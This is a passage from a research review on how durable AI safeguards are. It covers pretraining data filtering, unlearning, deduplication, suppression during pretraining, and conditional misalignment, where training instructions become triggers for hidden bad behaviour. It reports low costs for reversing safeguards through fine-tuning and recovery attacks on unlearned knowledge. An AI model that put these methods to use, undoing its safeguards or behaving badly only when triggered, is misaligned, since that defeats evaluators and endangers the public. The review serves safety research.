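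A safeguard that withstands 305 million tokens of fine-tuning is still cheap to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a fine-tuning run of that length costs about $50 and that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for under $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle, because the dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

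Maiwald and colleagues studied models that predict protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting those proteins, with little loss on others. The effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. The filter's effect also varied across virus families. One family accounted for about three quarters of the lost performance in predicting sequences, and for some other families the models predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as before.

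These recoveries differ from cases where a model reproduces memorised books after fine-tuning on other authors' work. Filtering had removed the knowledge, but Maiwald and colleagues gave the model the missing data, so it could learn the subject from scratch. A model that has learned much about related subjects can learn a missing one quickly, and no filter can prevent that without also removing the related subjects.

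According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering pretraining data seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to attack than models trained with it, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to toxic language to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which need no particular facts. Much of what jailbreaks obtain depends on such tendencies. For example, removing every document that mentions doctors would not stop a model from forging a doctor's note.

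Useful and dangerous facts also appear in the same documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserves more of the surrounding material. They accept that a developer would ideally control who gets knowledge that has both good and bad uses, and they recommend filtering only because safeguards added later are so weak.

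### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using what a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But every combination failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the subject and supplied the abstract.

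This matters more as models gain web search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a document through a search tool could also read it without the model's help. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model might still help by combining or explaining several documents. A company that runs its own model could also use this property to give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

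*Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could misuse alignment methods, observes that information missing from pretraining returns only if someone later trains the model on it or puts it in the prompt. Filtering is therefore a good safeguard, but it is also a good tool for censorship because ordinary users can't ask about something they don't know is missing.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes extra copies of a text but leaves the subject in the data. It should reduce recitation considerably, because models memorise repeated passages best. Removing exact copies is not enough, though, because models can still learn to complete many of the same passages from the near-duplicates and fragments that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues studied. For example, a simple search would miss text from a famous novel in quotations, study guides and altered copies.

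Deduplication offers no comparable protection against jailbreaks, because a model can learn a fact from documents that word it differently. O'Brien and colleagues used a deduplicated collection, and their unfiltered model still learned the biology they wanted to keep out.

### Unlearning after pretraining

Retraining a large model without certain documents is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove knowledge from a finished one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a strict standard called exact unlearning. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from data $D$, and let $D_f$ be the part to forget. An unlearning method $U$ is exact if

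$$U(A(D), D_f) \sim A(D \setminus D_f),$$

which means that its results have the same distribution as models trained without $D_f$ from the start. Nobody can afford to guarantee this for a large language model. Practical methods are approximate, and it is hard to verify whether they delete knowledge or only suppress it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether an attacker who knows some of the unlearned facts can recover the rest. They fine-tuned the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have unlearned, then asked about others that nobody could infer from them. Suppose a model has unlearned the birthdays of 200 people. Teaching it 100 of the birthdays provides no clue to the rest, so if it then gets the rest right too, they were still in the weights. For information from pretraining, this attack recovered 88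 per cent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Deeb and Roger also warn that researchers who teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and then remove them may overestimate how well unlearning works.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reached a similar conclusion about two unlearning methods. Rephrasing a question or putting five example questions before it could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data almost completely restored the original performance. These methods have the same weakness as refusal training, and they also damaged the models' general abilities.

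### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether it helps to intervene before pretraining ends. They trained models with up to about a billion parameters on web text from which they had filtered most medical documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. For comparison, they applied RMU, a standard unlearning method, to models trained only on the filtered data, using the same number of medical tokens.

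They then fine-tuned every model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did. The table shows how many tokens this took.

| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 0.13 million tokens | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
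| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining was nearly 14 times as hard to undo as unlearning afterwards. This is the most direct evidence that the timing of a safeguard matters, though the two methods differ in more than timing. Suppression that began partway through pretraining was harder to undo than suppression from the first step, but in the 521-million-parameter model it did more damage to general knowledge and biology.

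Suppression had moderate side effects. The largest model with suppression predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered one. It became somewhat worse at biology questions, which overlap with medicine, but its decline on medical questions was much larger.

The model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, and an attacker needed only about 0.01% as much text to restore its predictions of medical papers. The filtered models also stopped resisting after about 100,000 tokens, whereas those of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 305 million. Much of this difference probably comes from how recovery was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning enough facts to answer questions. Answers to medical questions did recover more slowly in the largest models.

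### A fix that passes ordinary tests

A remedy can look successful because the tests differ too much from the situations in which it fails. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in models trained to behave badly. Earlier work had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues studied three ways of preventing or repairing it.

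The simplest method was to mix the insecure code with good conversations. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture that was 90 per cent insecure code gave bad answers to a standard set of questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 25.0 per cent when the model was also instructed to format its answers as Python code. Another mixture combined ordinary recipes with fish recipes that included a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model behaved well when someone mentioned being bored on a road trip, but not when they mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

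Training on good conversations afterwards worked better and removed most of the problem. After 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o still gave bad answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the formatting instruction, about ten times as often as without it.

The third approach adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model does not adopt it in general. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, the model rarely or never called itself Hitler when the instruction was absent. It did so almost every time when the instruction was present, and quite often when told never to adopt an unexpected character. The instruction had become a trigger for the behaviour, and the opposite instruction was similar enough to trigger it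 too.

These experiments concern behaviour that researchers added by fine-tuning, so they do not prove that safety training hides pretraining knowledge in the same way. They do show that a few words in a prompt can trigger bad behaviour in a model that does well on standard questions. A developer testing any of the remedies above should include prompts that resemble the data the remedy was meant to override.

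### What the four views predict

If fine-tuning mainly controls which knowledge a model expresses, safeguards added after pretraining should be easy to undo, even with unrelated training data, but undoing them should not bring back knowledge that was never in the pretraining data. Both predictions have held, so this part of the gap seems to result from adding safety after knowledge. Filtered knowledge is often easy to teach the model later, which is consistent with this view.

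If divergence is a fault in the attention mechanism, repairing the neurons that create false attention sinks should prevent it, but training a model to refuse should not. Yona and colleagues' patch fits this prediction, but the evidence for it is limited, and they did not test it on a chat model that recites training data after diverging. Filtering and deduplicating the training data would leave such a model with less to recite. We cannot use this explanation of divergence to predict which remedies would work against most jailbreaks.

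If safety behaviour is concentrated in a few places, extending it should help most against attacks that bypass those places. The results of recovery training fit this prediction. It nearly eliminated attacks that supply the opening of a reply, but only halved the success of automated string search and had no effect on AutoDAN. The weakness late in a reply therefore seems to be an accident of the training data, which contained no half-finished harmful answers. The written decision and the inserted marker both succeed by controlling a small part of the output or input, which also supports the idea that safety behaviour is concentrated.

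If attacks exploit conflicting aims and gaps in safety training, a remedy should work less well outside the conditions it covered, and stronger refusal should make the model somewhat less helpful. Recovery training did work less well at 500 tokens, and the written decision led to many more wrong refusals. The curriculum caused almost no wrong refusals, which seems to contradict the second prediction. It also cut harmful replies by about three quarters, from 29.7 to 7.5 per cent for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data and from 16.5 to 4.4 per cent for common kinds. The larger percentage-point fall for rare kinds seems to contradict the first prediction, but they were still less safe than the common kinds, so the better order of training had narrowed the gap in coverage without closing it.
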